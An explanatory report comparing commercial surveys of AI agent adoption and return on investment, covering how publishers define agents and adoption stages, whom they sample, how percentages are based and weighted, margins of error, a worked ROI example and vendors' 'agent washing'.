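# Commercial surveys of AI agent adoption and return on investment: what they measure and how far they agree

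## What the surveys are and the terms needed to read them

In commercial surveys of AI agent adoption, consultancies, software vendors and research firms ask business executives whether their companies use AI agents and what the companies earn from them. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps of a task with tools, such as a company's email or its order database. Dozens of these surveys have appeared since 2024, and their results differ widely.

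Four headline figures on agent adoption from 2025 range from 23% to 79%. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 79% of executives said their companies were already adopting agents. Google Cloud's *The ROI of AI 2025* (2025) found that 52% had agents in production, meaning in live use. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) found that 42% had deployed at least some agents. *The state of AI in 2025*, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy McKinsey, found that 23% were "scaling" agents, McKinsey's term for expanding their use within at least one business function.

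| Publisher | Headline | What respondents reported | Another count from the same survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 79% | The company is already adopting agents | About 13% have adopted them fully, in almost all workflows |
| Google Cloud | 52% | The company, already a user of generative AI, has agents in production | 39% have more than ten agents |
| KPMG | 42% | The organisation has deployed at least some agents | 97% have deployed agents or are piloting them |
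| Singla and colleagues (McKinsey) | 23% | The organisation is scaling agents | 62% are at least experimenting |

All four answers can be honest because the publishers asked different questions. An American retailer with $2 billion in revenue might have one working agent, which answers customers' questions about deliveries, and no plans to extend it. Its executives could truthfully tell PwC that the company is adopting agents, Google Cloud that it has one in production, and KPMG that it has deployed some, but they would have to tell McKinsey that it is not scaling them.

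Much of the difference between the headline figures comes from what each publisher counted as adoption, as the last column of the table shows. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), the slides that report the 42%, put another 55% of organisations at the pilot stage. If KPMG had counted pilots as adoption, its figure would have been the highest of the four. PwC's could have been the lowest if it had counted only full adoption, which 17% of its adopters, or about 13% of everyone it asked, reported. Using the same threshold would not make the figures agree, because the publishers also surveyed different kinds of company and worded their definitions of an agent differently.

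### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot replies to a person's questions with text, and the person decides what to do next. An agent can also act on other systems. Suppose a supplier bills a company for 120 chairs when it ordered 100. A chatbot can give the accounts clerk advice and perhaps a draft email. An agent with access to the purchasing system can compare the invoice with the order, find the discrepancy, check the delivery record, put the payment on hold and write to the supplier, stopping for the clerk's approval where the company requires it.

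The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents roughly as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them with some independence, using tools when a goal requires it. But there is no single accepted definition. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, counts about ten proposed definitions in a single OECD report and blames marketing labels for part of the confusion. Products have also changed while keeping the same name. ChatGPT was only a language model when it launched in November 2022. It gained web browsing in March 2023 and, in June 2025, support for a standard that let it work with a much broader range of other companies' applications. By then PwC had finished its survey and McKinsey was just starting. An executive whose staff used ChatGPT every day could have answered in April that the company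 did not use agents and in July that it did, even if it had bought nothing new.

PwC itself warns that reports of full adoption often reflect excitement about what agents could do, and that many employees use agentic features built into ordinary business software to update records or answer questions.

In 2024 the same publishers were mostly asking about generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or code on request. Singla and colleagues report that 33% of respondents said their organisations used it in 2023, 65% and then 71% in two surveys in 2024, and 79% in 2025. Now that nearly four in five respondents answer yes, the question no longer separates companies very well, which may be one reason the headlines shifted to agents. Vendors' sales conversations shifted too. Parker (2025), in *The ROI of AI*, a post by a Google Cloud vice president, recalls that customers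 had mainly asked about language models the year before.

Survey titles began to mention agents before the questions treated them separately from other AI. Google Cloud's 2025 report has a subtitle about agents, but its best-known result on returns, that 74% of executives see one, is about generative AI. Parker's post cites the 74% under a title about agents, without saying that it refers to generative AI. KPMG reports $130 million in planned investment per company, which it calls "AI investment" in its press release and "GenAI investment" in its slides. Both documents place the sum beside the figures on agents. Surveys began to separate these categories only later. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), respondents answered separately about chatbots, software coding agents and other agents. Forty-seven percent said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise,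 compared with about two in ten for each kind of agent.

### Who publishes the surveys and who uses them

Nearly all the publishers sell products or services that are in greater demand when interest in AI grows. Consultancies sell advice and help with installing systems. According to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026), Boston Consulting Group earned a quarter of its $14.4 billion revenue in 2025 from AI work, or about $3.6 billion. PwC's survey page recommends an operating system for agents and names PwC's own product as an example. In August 2025 PwC (2025) announced more than 120 agents developed with Google Cloud, so two of the four publishers in the table are business partners in selling agents. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have invested in the company that OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, launched to install AI in other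 businesses.

Cloud and software vendors sell agents and the computing power that agents run on. Parker's post on the 52% has a "Contact Sales" box near the top. A year later, Parker (2026) reported in *How AI ROI Leaders prioritize investments for real business outcomes* that 84% of 2,403 executives saw increasing financial returns from AI. That page also invites readers to try a Google product. Vendors may also be sponsors, paying an outside firm for research and then publishing it. The 2025 Google Cloud report includes an average return of 727% over three years for businesses using Google Cloud's services. Google Cloud paid IDC, a market research firm, for the paper that figure comes from.

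Analyst firms such as IDC and Gartner make most of their money by selling research and advice. Of Gartner's $6.5 billion revenue in 2025, $5.1 billion came from the segment that sells these under contract, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Gartner's clients include both companies choosing which AI to buy and vendors selling it. Vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of its contract value, according to its report for 2024.

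University projects make up a smaller group, which has produced at least one very famous figure. In August 2025 NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that 95% of organisations had got zero return on generative AI. NANDA has a stake of its own, because it is working on new tools and bad news about existing ones does not harm it. Quinn's *95% of AI Pilots Deliver Zero ROI, Finds MIT Study* quotes the project's claim to be building "the foundational infrastructure for an Internet of AI Agents".

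A reader cannot tell from such interests whether a figure is too high or too low. High adoption figures can persuade hesitant buyers that they are late, and PwC says that companies that stop at pilots will fall behind. Low figures can sell consulting just as well. Commenting on McKinsey's 23%, its senior fellow Michael Chui said that with agents "it takes hard work to do it well", and consultancies sell help with that work.

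The survey figures reach boards, investors and policymakers. In KPMG's survey, 78% of business leaders reported significant pressure from investors and boards to demonstrate the value of AI, and boards can use surveys to compare their own company with others. Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) described the reaction to the 95% figure, and Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, reported that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5% and those of the software company Palantir nearly 10%. OpenAI's chief executive had warned of a bubble at about the same time, so the study was at most part of the cause. Policymakers use company surveys where official numbers are scarce. For example, the OECD cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, as evidence that uptake of agents is growing. Nearly half of the respondents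 used agents or planned to.

### Terms for reading a percentage

The *base* of a percentage is the group it is a share of. Google Cloud's 52% is a share of executives whose organisations already use generative AI in production. THE Journal's *Google Cloud Study* (2025), a trade press report, first describes it as a share of "enterprise organizations" and mentions the restriction only in the next paragraph. If 79% of all companies use generative AI, as in McKinsey's sample, and none of the others has agents, then 52% of users is about 41% of all companies. This is a rough estimate, since the two firms surveyed different people. Publishers sometimes convert figures to a different base themselves and call this *rebasing*. McKinsey asked about agents in a business function, such as marketing, only if respondents reported regular AI use in that function, then recalculated the answers as shares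 of the whole sample. On that base, no more than 10% of respondents were scaling agents in any single function.

A *wave* is one round of a survey that a publisher repeats. In KPMG's quarterly survey, the share of organisations with deployed agents rose from 11% to 33% to 42% over the first three waves of 2025. An *online panel* is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. A publisher can find several hundred executives there within days, but the panel is not a random sample of companies.

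*Weighting* means counting some answers more than others so that the sample resembles a target population. McKinsey weights by each country's contribution to world economic output. If a country produces 20% of that output but supplies only 10% of the respondents, each of its answers counts double. This corrects the mix of countries but not any tendency for AI enthusiasts to reply more often than others.

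*EBIT*, earnings before interest and taxes, measures the operating profit of a whole company. A firm with $100 million in revenue and $90 million in operating costs has an EBIT of $10 million, and if AI accounts for $500,000 of it, the effect is 5%. *Enterprise-level impact* is an effect on the revenue, cost or profit of the whole company, which is a harder test to meet than an improvement in one task or department. Singla and colleagues found that 39% of respondents attributed any EBIT effect to AI, and most of those respondents put it at less than 5%. In McKinsey's 2026 edition, the share reporting any effect was 37%.

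### A worked return on investment

*Return on investment*, or ROI, is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost:

ROI = (gain − cost) ÷ cost

The formula is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what to include in it. In an invented example, a retailer installs a customer-service agent that settles 100,000 enquiries in its first year. Each one saves $4 of an employee's time, so the gain is $400,000. The costs are as follows.

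| Cost in the first year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Licence and usage fees | $120,000 |
| Integration with the order and payment systems | $150,000 |
| Staff who maintain the agent | $90,000 |
| Staff who review its answers | $100,000 |
| Total | $460,000 |

The retailer has lost $60,000, so its ROI is −60,000 ÷ 460,000, or −13%. If the two staff costs are left out, the total cost drops to $270,000, and the same work by the agent yields a gain of $130,000, or an ROI of +48%.

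A company can arrive at the second answer without cheating, because licences and integration come with invoices, while the people who maintain the agent and check its replies were already on the payroll, perhaps in another department. Google Cloud asked companies what share of their IT spending goes to AI, and told them to include talent, licences, hardware and infrastructure, and application development. The hours a customer-service employee spends checking an agent's replies would probably not be counted in the IT budget. Usage fees can also be hard to track. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) found that only 26% of organisations could see in real time what running AI at scale was costing them.

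The ROI also depends on the period measured. The retailer pays for integration only once, so if nothing else changes, it gains $1.2 million over three years against costs of $1.08 million, an ROI of +11% with every cost included. However, the gain may be overstated. Four dollars of an employee's time is worth four dollars to the company only if it then spends less on staff or gets other useful work done in that time. If that happens for only half of the enquiries, the first-year gain is $200,000 and the ROI is −57%.

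Most publishers ask executives for an impression of the return rather than for this calculation. Each executive decides privately which costs to count, what the saved time was worth and how many years to include.

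## Who was asked, and whom the answers represent

A survey percentage describes companies in general only if the people who answered resemble those who did not. The publishers reached very different groups. PwC questioned 308 people in the United States within a week, while McKinsey gathered replies from about a hundred countries over more than a month. The table compares six surveys, including the one behind KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025. It also includes a yearly survey from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, which Korst and Puntoni (2025) describe in *Accountable Acceleration*. "C-suite" means chief executives, chief financial officers and others of that rank.

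| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Job levels | Countries | Smallest company | Weighting | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues (McKinsey) | 25 June–29 July 2025 | 1,993 | All levels | 105 | No minimum stated; 38% work at organisations with revenue over $1 billion | By each country's share of world output | McKinsey |
| McKinsey, 2026 edition | 4 May–8 June 2026 | 1,719 | All levels | 97 | No minimum stated; 36% work at organisations with revenue over $1 billion | By each country's share of world output | McKinsey |
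| PwC | 22–28 April 2025 | 308 | 33% C-suite, 13% vice presidents, 54% directors | US | None stated | None stated | PwC |
| KPMG | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 130 | C-suite and "business leaders" | US | $1 billion in revenue | None stated | KPMG |
| Google Cloud | 18 April–3 June 2025 | 3,466 | Directors to chief executives | 20 markets | Over 100 employees and $10 million in revenue | None stated | Google Cloud |
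| Korst and Puntoni | 26 June–11 July 2025 | 801 | 46% vice presidents or higher, 54% managers and directors | US | 1,000 employees and over $50 million in revenue | None stated | Wharton Human-AI Research |

AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, asks researchers in its survey description template to give the dates of data collection and the number of respondents from each list or panel. KPMG's press release gives no dates. None of the five publishers names the lists its respondents came from or states what share of the people it invited replied. McKinsey must have some idea of this share, because it weights its data "to adjust for differences in response rates". Of its 1,719 respondents in 2026, 552 had also answered in 2025.

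### Large companies and existing AI users

KPMG's floor of $1 billion in revenue excludes nearly every company in the United States, and large companies tend to be further along with agents. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, compared with 22% of respondents from smaller organisations. McKinsey would have reported 40% if it had used KPMG's floor. If it had picked companies at random, nearly all would have been small, and the result would have been close to 22% or perhaps lower, since McKinsey's "smaller" group includes companies with revenue of several hundred million dollars.

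McKinsey describes its respondents as representing "the full range of regions, industries, company sizes", so every kind of company is included, though not necessarily in its true proportion. Its weighting corrects the mix of countries but not of company sizes.

Google Cloud mentions no weighting, so each region counts in proportion to the number of people the firm recruited there. Mexico and Brazil supplied 701 respondents, about as many as Japan, India, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia combined. This imbalance does little to distort the overall adoption figure of 52%. Reported adoption of agents ranged from 46% in North America to 64% in Asia-Pacific, so reweighting the regions could not move the overall figure outside that range, and halving Latin America's weight would hardly change it. Google Cloud warns that it has not adjusted the regional results for cultural bias, which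 could include a greater tendency in some countries to answer yes.

The filter on AI use matters more, because the sample of 3,466 excludes companies that had never used generative AI or had tried it and given up. Agents were in use at 49% of organisations with 100 to 499 employees and at 52% of those with 1,000 or more. The filter may also explain why this difference is so small, since it would have removed most small companies that lag behind in AI before the question about agents.

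### Changing the base

A reader who wants a figure for all organisations has to put the missing ones back. The general formula is:

share of all organisations with agents = (share of AI users with agents × share of organisations using AI) + (share of non-users with agents × share of organisations not using AI)

With Google Cloud's 52%, the 79% from Singla and colleagues and no agents among the other 21% of organisations, the formula gives the estimate of 41% already mentioned:

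0.52 × 0.79 + 0 × 0.21 ≈ 0.41

The safest of the assumptions is that non-users of generative AI have no agents, because today's agents run on the same models as other generative AI. Even if 5% of these non-users had an agent somewhere, the total would rise by only one percentage point.

The riskier assumption is that 79% applies to the companies Google Cloud would have approached. Google Cloud left out companies with 100 employees or fewer, while McKinsey states no minimum. Larger companies use AI more, so the rate among companies with more than 100 employees could well be higher. If it were 88%, the result would be 46%.

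Google Cloud also required companies to have generative AI in production, whereas McKinsey's 79% can include companies that are only trying it out. Of the organisations using AI of any kind in McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% were still experimenting. If the same share of generative AI users were experimenting, and Google Cloud would have excluded them, the multiplier falls from 79% to about 54% and the result to 28%. A reasonable central guess is 41%, but any figure from just under 30% to the mid-40s would be defensible.

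Converting a share of adopters into a share of all respondents is much safer when the adoption rate comes from the same survey, because it needs no assumption about other companies. In PwC's survey, 79% of respondents had adopted agents and 66% of those adopters reported higher productivity, so about 52% of all respondents reported the gain.

### Respondents and companies

Most of these percentages are shares of people, but readers tend to take them as shares of companies. The two can differ when a company has more than one respondent. Suppose ten people reply to a survey. Five work for one bank that is scaling agents, and the other five each work for a different company that is not. Half of the respondents report scaling, but only one of the six companies is doing it.

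McKinsey labels its charts "% of respondents" and does not say it limited each company to one reply. Yet in the 2026 edition its senior partner Dan Tinkoff writes that "only 37 percent of organizations" report a positive effect on operating profit. Nobody outside McKinsey can tell how many of the 1,719 respondents share an employer. Large companies are the most likely to appear more than once because they employ more people. They are also the most likely to be scaling agents, so any duplication would probably raise the figure. Colleagues tend to give similar answers about their employer, so five replies from one bank provide less information than replies from five different banks.

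### What senior people know

Publishers have a good reason to survey senior people. A marketing employee can describe what AI does for a campaign but may not know what the company spends on it or whether the warehouse uses an agent. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, argue that senior executives have "the best line of sight" on how AI will affect their firms and good reasons to be well informed about it.

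In McKinsey's 2025 survey, Singla and colleagues asked only respondents who knew their organisation's operating budget what share of its digital budget went to AI. About 1,200 of the 1,753 respondents at AI-using organisations answered, which suggests that nearly a third did not know the operating budget. This is some evidence that a survey asking people at every level about spending will collect many guesses unless it screens out those who don't know, as McKinsey did.

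Even McKinsey's "all levels" sample is mostly senior. In 2026, nearly three-quarters of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs were senior managers or above: 654 were at C-level and 424 were other executives and senior managers, compared with 217 midlevel managers and 195 individual contributors, meaning employees who manage nobody.

Senior executives who know the budget are not necessarily neutral judges, because they have often chosen or approved the projects themselves. Korst and Puntoni give the clearest evidence that rank affects the answers. In their survey, 81% of vice presidents and more senior people said their company's return on generative AI was positive, compared with 69% of managers and directors. The gap was wider for returns described as significantly positive, which 45% of the senior group reported, compared with 27% of managers and directors. Managers and directors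 were also twice as likely to say that it was too early to tell.

These gaps allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of respondents can change a headline figure. Korst and Puntoni's overall figure for positive returns was 74%. It would have been 81% with only vice presidents and above, and 69% with only managers and directors, a difference of 12 points for the same question. PwC's sample has the same split, with 46% at vice president or above and 54% below. PwC calls all of them "senior executives", while Korst and Puntoni count directors as "mid-managers".

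Korst and Puntoni call the mid-managers "more realistic" because they see more of the daily work. That is plausible, but their survey cannot prove it, since a director may also be unaware of savings in another department. Answers to their question about speed do suggest that respondents were too optimistic overall. Seventy-three percent said their organisation was adopting generative AI more quickly than others, and only 9% said more slowly. Among vice presidents and above, 85% said more quickly. In a representative sample, about as many companies should be slower than the typical one as faster. Either fast adopters were overrepresented or many respondents flattered their employers, or both.

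In McKinsey's 2026 survey, people at all levels were about equally likely to say that AI had improved their own productivity. But 47% of midlevel managers and individual contributors reported a strain such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

### Executives and their staff

The best way to test how rank affects answers would be to ask an executive and employees of the same company the same questions. None of the comparisons below does this, so we can't separate the effect of rank from differences between employers.

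Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed American employees. According to Fortune (2026), American executives used AI for 1.7 hours a week and employees for 1.8. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% and raise productivity by 2.3% over the next three years, while employees expected employment to rise by about 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%. Fortune notes that the two groups did not necessarily work at the same firms. Still, people at different levels seem to agree more on how much they use AI than on how it will affect their company.

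Companies that sell AI training have published wider gaps between leaders and employees. Multiverse, one of them, found that 59% of British leaders said AI had become part of everyday work, while 42% of employees reported using it daily. *UK leaders overestimate everyday use of AI at work* (Salivio, 2026) presents this as a difference between perception and practice. But both groups could be right, because AI can be part of everyday work at a company where fewer than half of the staff use it every day.

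In a survey that SmarterX, an AI education firm, discusses on its website, 80% of C-suite executives said their company had AI tools with clear access and processes, but only 32% of individual contributors agreed. This gap may arise partly because the two groups work at companies of different sizes. A chief executive who answers an open survey may well run a firm of ten people, where everyone knows which tools are available, while an individual contributor is more likely to work at a large company. The gap may also arise partly because companies fail to tell staff which tools they can use.

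Executives can also miss AI that their staff have brought in themselves. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) asked public employees whether they used AI and whether their organisation had adopted it. In every region, more employees used AI than said their organisation had adopted it. Among education staff in the European Union, 86% used AI and 22% said their organisation had adopted it. A survey that asks managers only about official adoption would miss most of this use.

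*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a matched comparison. It compares 2024 answers from European workers with answers from enterprises, matched by country and sector but not by company. In some places many enterprises reported AI and few workers did, probably because the AI ran in systems that staff never see. Slovenia's enterprises reported about as much AI as Germany's and Austria's, but its workers reported roughly half as much use as workers in those countries. Less often, workers reported high use and enterprises did not, which is consistent with employees using chatbots on their own initiative. Managers are more likely than the average employee to know about AI such as an agent that checks invoices overnight.

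### The margin of error

For a random sample, a standard formula gives the range within which chance alone could have moved a result. The 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. KPMG's figure for deployed agents was 42%, from a sample of 130, and fell to 26% a quarter later. For the 42% figure, the square root of 0.42 × 0.58 / 130 is 0.043, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. If KPMG had drawn its respondents at random, the true share would probably lie between about 33% and 51%. For Google Cloud's 52% and 3,466 respondents, the same formula gives 1.7 points.

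KPMG's sample size is uncertain. The text of its release gives 130 respondents, but two tables on the same page each total 305 answers, one of them for a question that allowed only one choice. The text also reports that 44% of leaders expect agents to take lead roles in managing some projects, while the table gives 46%. Perhaps the 130 are the large-company part of a wider sample, but KPMG does not explain. With 305 respondents, the margin of error would shrink to 5.5 points.

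A more serious problem is that the formula accounts only for chance variation in which companies are selected. It assumes that every company had a known chance of selection and that all those selected replied. For example, a publisher might invite 1,000 companies, of which 300 have agents. If companies with agents are keener to talk about AI, 20% of them might reply, compared with 10% of the rest. The publisher would then receive 130 replies, 60 from companies with agents and 70 from companies without. It would report that 46% of companies have agents, with a margin of error of 8.6 points. The true figure is 30%, well outside the margin. Inviting ten times as many companies would shrink the margin but leave the result at 46%.

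Online panels are prone to this problem because people choose whether to join and which surveys to answer. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), written by a task force of the pollsters' association, found that response rates from such panels had in many cases fallen to 10% or less. Even a large American panel of 3 million people included only about 2% of adult internet users. If every member were invited and 10% replied, about two in every thousand adult internet users would have taken part. The task force advised researchers to avoid these panels when they want accurate estimates for a whole population, but accepted them for other purposes.

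Later evidence supports this. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* compared several sampling methods on 50 measures whose true values were known from other sources. Random samples, whether surveyed by telephone or online, were the most accurate, and opt-in panels were the least. Both works deal with the general public. No such true values exist for checking executives' answers about AI agents, so the size of the error in those surveys is unknown.

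Pollsters disagree about whether to print a margin of error for a panel. Langer (2026), in slides for AAPOR's conference, quotes the association's statement that doing so for an opt-in sample "is misleading". AAPOR's 2016 guidance was more permissive. It encouraged researchers to choose a method that suits their design, and listed the simple formula above among four that researchers commonly use. For the surveys in the table, the margin is best read as the minimum uncertainty. A difference smaller than the margin may be chance, and a larger one may still come from who replied.

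Panels can also include people who lie about who they are. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, notes that people join panels for offers of rewards or money, and Baker and colleagues describe members who tailored their answers to screening questions in order to qualify. The risk grows when the target group is rare. Suppose a panel of 1,000 people includes 20 real executives, and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to be one. The survey then admits 49 impostors and 20 executives, so 71% of its "executives" are fake. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found even higher shares, up to 80%, in paid online surveys of narrow groups. For their American survey, staff phone potential respondents to confirm their position and company, and do not pay them. The methods notes of the six commercial and university surveys do not mention a check of this kind, so the size of the problem in those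 surveys is unknown.

### What difference a sponsor makes

A sponsor's name can influence who takes part in a survey. Yotzov and colleagues report that the backing of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the Bank of England made it much easier to recruit senior executives, some of whom wanted to keep up their relationship with the central bank. A vendor's name could also attract its own customers. Google Cloud ran its survey with an outside firm, National Research Group, and does not say whether respondents knew who was paying for it.

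It is much less clear whether a sponsor's name also changes what executives say about AI. An experiment could settle this by sending the same questions to similar executives under two different names, but no published survey of agent adoption appears to have done so. Comparing existing surveys helps only a little. Korst and Puntoni's university-sponsored survey found that 58% of decision makers said their organisations used agents in some way, compared with 52% in Google Cloud's survey of companies already using generative AI. If vendors' money were the main reason for high figures, Google Cloud's figure should be the higher one. But the Wharton survey's question was open-ended and counted any use, and others besides the university had an interest. GBK Collective, the marketing consultancy where Korst is a partner, carried out the research, and Korst also founded an AI consultancy.

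The sponsor's influence is easier to see in which results it prints first. The first percentage in Google Cloud's report is 88%, the share of "agentic AI early adopters" that see a return on generative AI. These are the 460 of 3,466 respondents whose organisations already use agents widely and plan to spend at least half of their future AI budgets on them. The figure for the whole sample was 74%.

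## What counts as an agent, and what counts as using one

Two executives whose companies run identical software can give opposite answers when a survey asks whether they use AI agents. One may count any AI product that does more than chat as an agent, while the other counts only systems that work without supervision. They may also disagree about whether a trial with five employees counts as use. A publisher can reduce both kinds of disagreement by defining "agent" in the questionnaire and letting respondents choose from a list of adoption stages. Some publishers do both, and others seem to do neither.

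### The definitions

Singla and colleagues wrote their definition into the question, and McKinsey kept the same wording in 2026. Google Cloud also defined agents for its respondents. The software marketplace G2 surveyed 1,035 people who buy business software or influence its purchase, and it defines agents in the introduction to its report, *A Leap of Trust* (2025). The accounting firm EY prints its survey results beside a list of what "agentic AI" does. The table paraphrases all four. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT.

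| Publisher | What makes a system an agent | Where the definition appears |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues (McKinsey) | It runs on a foundation model, acts in the real world, and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously | In the question |
| Google Cloud | It is a specialised language model with a specific role, context and objectives, and it independently plans, reasons and performs tasks with access to data and other software | In the survey |
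| G2 | It can reason, plan, use tools and, above all, act | In the report's introduction |
| EY | It understands context, makes decisions and acts on them, and pursues complex goals step by step with little or no supervision | Beside the results |

Other publishers report on agents without defining them. No definition appears on the page for PwC's *AI Agent Survey* (2025), in the slides of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026), or on the page for CrewAI's *2026 State of Agentic AI Survey Report* (2026). CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives at large companies. If the three questionnaires had no definition either, each respondent had to decide what counted as an agent.

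All four published definitions require an agent to act and to work through a task in steps. They differ most on how independent it has to be. EY's list is the strictest, since it allows for limited supervision "if at all". Many products that companies buy as agents would not meet that standard. Among agent buyers who reviewed products on G2's website, 16% said their organisation always kept a person in the loop, another 29% allowed only limited autonomy, and 8% reported total autonomy.

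Google Cloud's wording is also loose about what counts as one agent. Suppose a company writes ten sets of instructions for a chatbot, one for each department, and gives each version its own documents and access to a database. The company could argue that it has ten agents, because each version has a role, a context and objectives. A stricter reader might see one chatbot with ten settings. Google Cloud's finding that 39% of organisations had more than ten agents therefore depends on what respondents count as one agent as well as on how much work the agents do.

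### Three borderline products

The definitions are easiest to compare on products that nearly qualify. The verdicts below apply the published wording to three of them.

| Product | McKinsey | Google Cloud | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that searches the web before it answers | No for one search, yes if it plans a long series of them | Arguably yes | No, unless it also acts on other systems |
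| An assistant in office software that summarises meetings and drafts emails on request | No | Doubtful | No |
| A fixed workflow that copies invoice data into the accounts and emails a manager | No | No | No |

A chatbot that looks up a tax rate changes nothing outside the conversation, so it hardly acts in the real world. But Singla and colleagues name "deep research", in which a system plans its own searches and compiles the results, as an agentic use that has developed quickly. The same chatbot can therefore count as an agent or not under McKinsey's definition, depending on which feature an employee selects. Google Cloud's report can be read as using a broader definition. Its chart of "AI agent maturity" begins with chatbots and information retrieval, and 43% of the executives whose organisations had agents said they used them for productivity and research.

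The office assistant fails McKinsey's test of autonomous planning because it waits for a person to start each task. An assistant with a set role comes closer to qualifying under Google Cloud's definition, which accepts ready-made agents as well as those a company builds itself. PwC goes further and treats features built into ordinary business software as agentic. Executives who do the same could report that their company uses agents because a software update added such features.

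The invoice workflow acts on other systems and takes several steps, but a programmer planned them all in advance. G2 separates agents from this older kind of automation by asking whether the system can handle exceptions. If an invoice arrives in an unfamiliar format, a fixed workflow may stop, while an agent can try to work out where the total is.

Agents are harder to distinguish from conventional automation when a company adds a language model to the workflow to read the invoices. The workflow now uses a foundation model, acts in the real world and completes several steps. It falls outside McKinsey's definition only because it doesn't plan, a requirement that a busy executive could easily overlook. Such mixtures are common. In G2's survey, 46% of respondents said their company combined agents with robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats set sequences of clicks and entries.

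### Agent washing

Vendors have a reason to call assistants and automation "agents", because the word sells better. Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for renaming existing products, such as assistants, RPA and chatbots, without giving them substantial new abilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were offering real ones. Gartner did not explain in its press release how it arrived at 130, so the number is best read as an informed opinion. Its advice to buyers fits the three borderline products. It recommends assistants for simple retrieval, ordinary automation for routine workflows, and agents for work that involves decisions.

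Office assistants are probably the most important borderline case for adoption figures. In August 2025 Gartner (2025) described calling assistants agents as the most common misconception about agents. It expected most business applications to include an assistant by the end of the year, but put the share with task-specific agents at less than 5%. Nearly every company that buys modern software therefore has an agent if executives count assistants, but far fewer do if they follow Gartner.

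In May 2026 Gartner (2026) warned that vendors of supply chain planning software were still relabelling conventional automation as agentic. Most "agentic" features in that market helped users ask questions and get recommendations but did little to change how companies made decisions. Some of the relabelled products may since have become agents, because a vendor can add the ability to plan and act in an update.

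Agent washing can raise an adoption figure even when executives answer honestly, because they may be repeating a vendor's label. The size of this effect is unknown because the publishers report whether executives say they have agents, but not which products they had in mind. Some buyers are sceptical. Only 48% of G2's respondents trusted vendors' claims about their agents' abilities and reliability. Gartner (2025) surveyed 413 marketing technology leaders, and 45% of those with agents in pilots or production said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Neither figure measures how many products are mislabelled, because a disappointing product can still be a genuine agent.

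### From planning to full use

Surveys also differ on when a company counts as using an agent. McKinsey's 2025 report describes four phases of AI use: *experimenting* is any use or early testing, *piloting* is putting AI to work on a first use case, *scaling* is extending it, and *fully scaled* is having integrated it throughout the organisation. Under these definitions, a retailer whose only agent answers questions about deliveries would be piloting, even if the agent had served every customer for a year, whereas Google Cloud would count the same agent as in production.

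Other publishers divide the stages differently. The consultancy Capgemini (Capgemini Research Institute, 2025) gave executives options ranging from exploring the potential of agents, through piloting, to partial and full-scale implementation. KPMG's slides for early 2026 put "scaling/deploying" in one category, which can include both a company with a single live agent and one that is installing agents everywhere.

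In February 2025 Salesforce (2025), which sells business software, published a YouGov survey of executives at large organisations in Australia and New Zealand. It found that 38% had "fully implemented" agentic AI and another 45% were experimenting with it or piloting it. A survey of 2,102 executives in 116 countries by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group found that 35% of companies were exploring agentic AI and another 44% planned to deploy it soon (BCG, 2025).

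The next table places these results on a common list of stages. Each percentage is the share of companies at that stage or beyond. The shares are calculated from each publisher's own base of respondents, except PwC's 41% and 13%, which are shares of everyone it asked.

| Stage | What the company is doing | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | It intends to try or deploy agents | 79% (BCG) |
| Experimenting | It tests agents in some way | 62% (Singla and colleagues), probably 79% (PwC) |
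| Piloting | It tries agents on a first, limited task | 97% (KPMG, third quarter of 2025), 37% (Capgemini Research Institute) |
| Live use | At least one agent does real work | 52% (Google Cloud), 42% (KPMG, third quarter of 2025), 57% (G2), 65% (CrewAI) |
| Scaling | It is extending agents to more of its work | 23% (Singla and colleagues), 41% (PwC), 81% (CrewAI) |
| Full use | It has agents throughout the organisation | 13% (PwC), 2% (Capgemini Research Institute), 38% (Salesforce) |

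Surveys by PwC, BCG and G2 all yield a figure of 79%, but it measures something different in each. PwC's is the share of companies that say they are adopting agents. BCG's is the sum of two groups, and more than half of the companies in them were only planning to deploy agents. G2's is the sum of its production and pilot groups.

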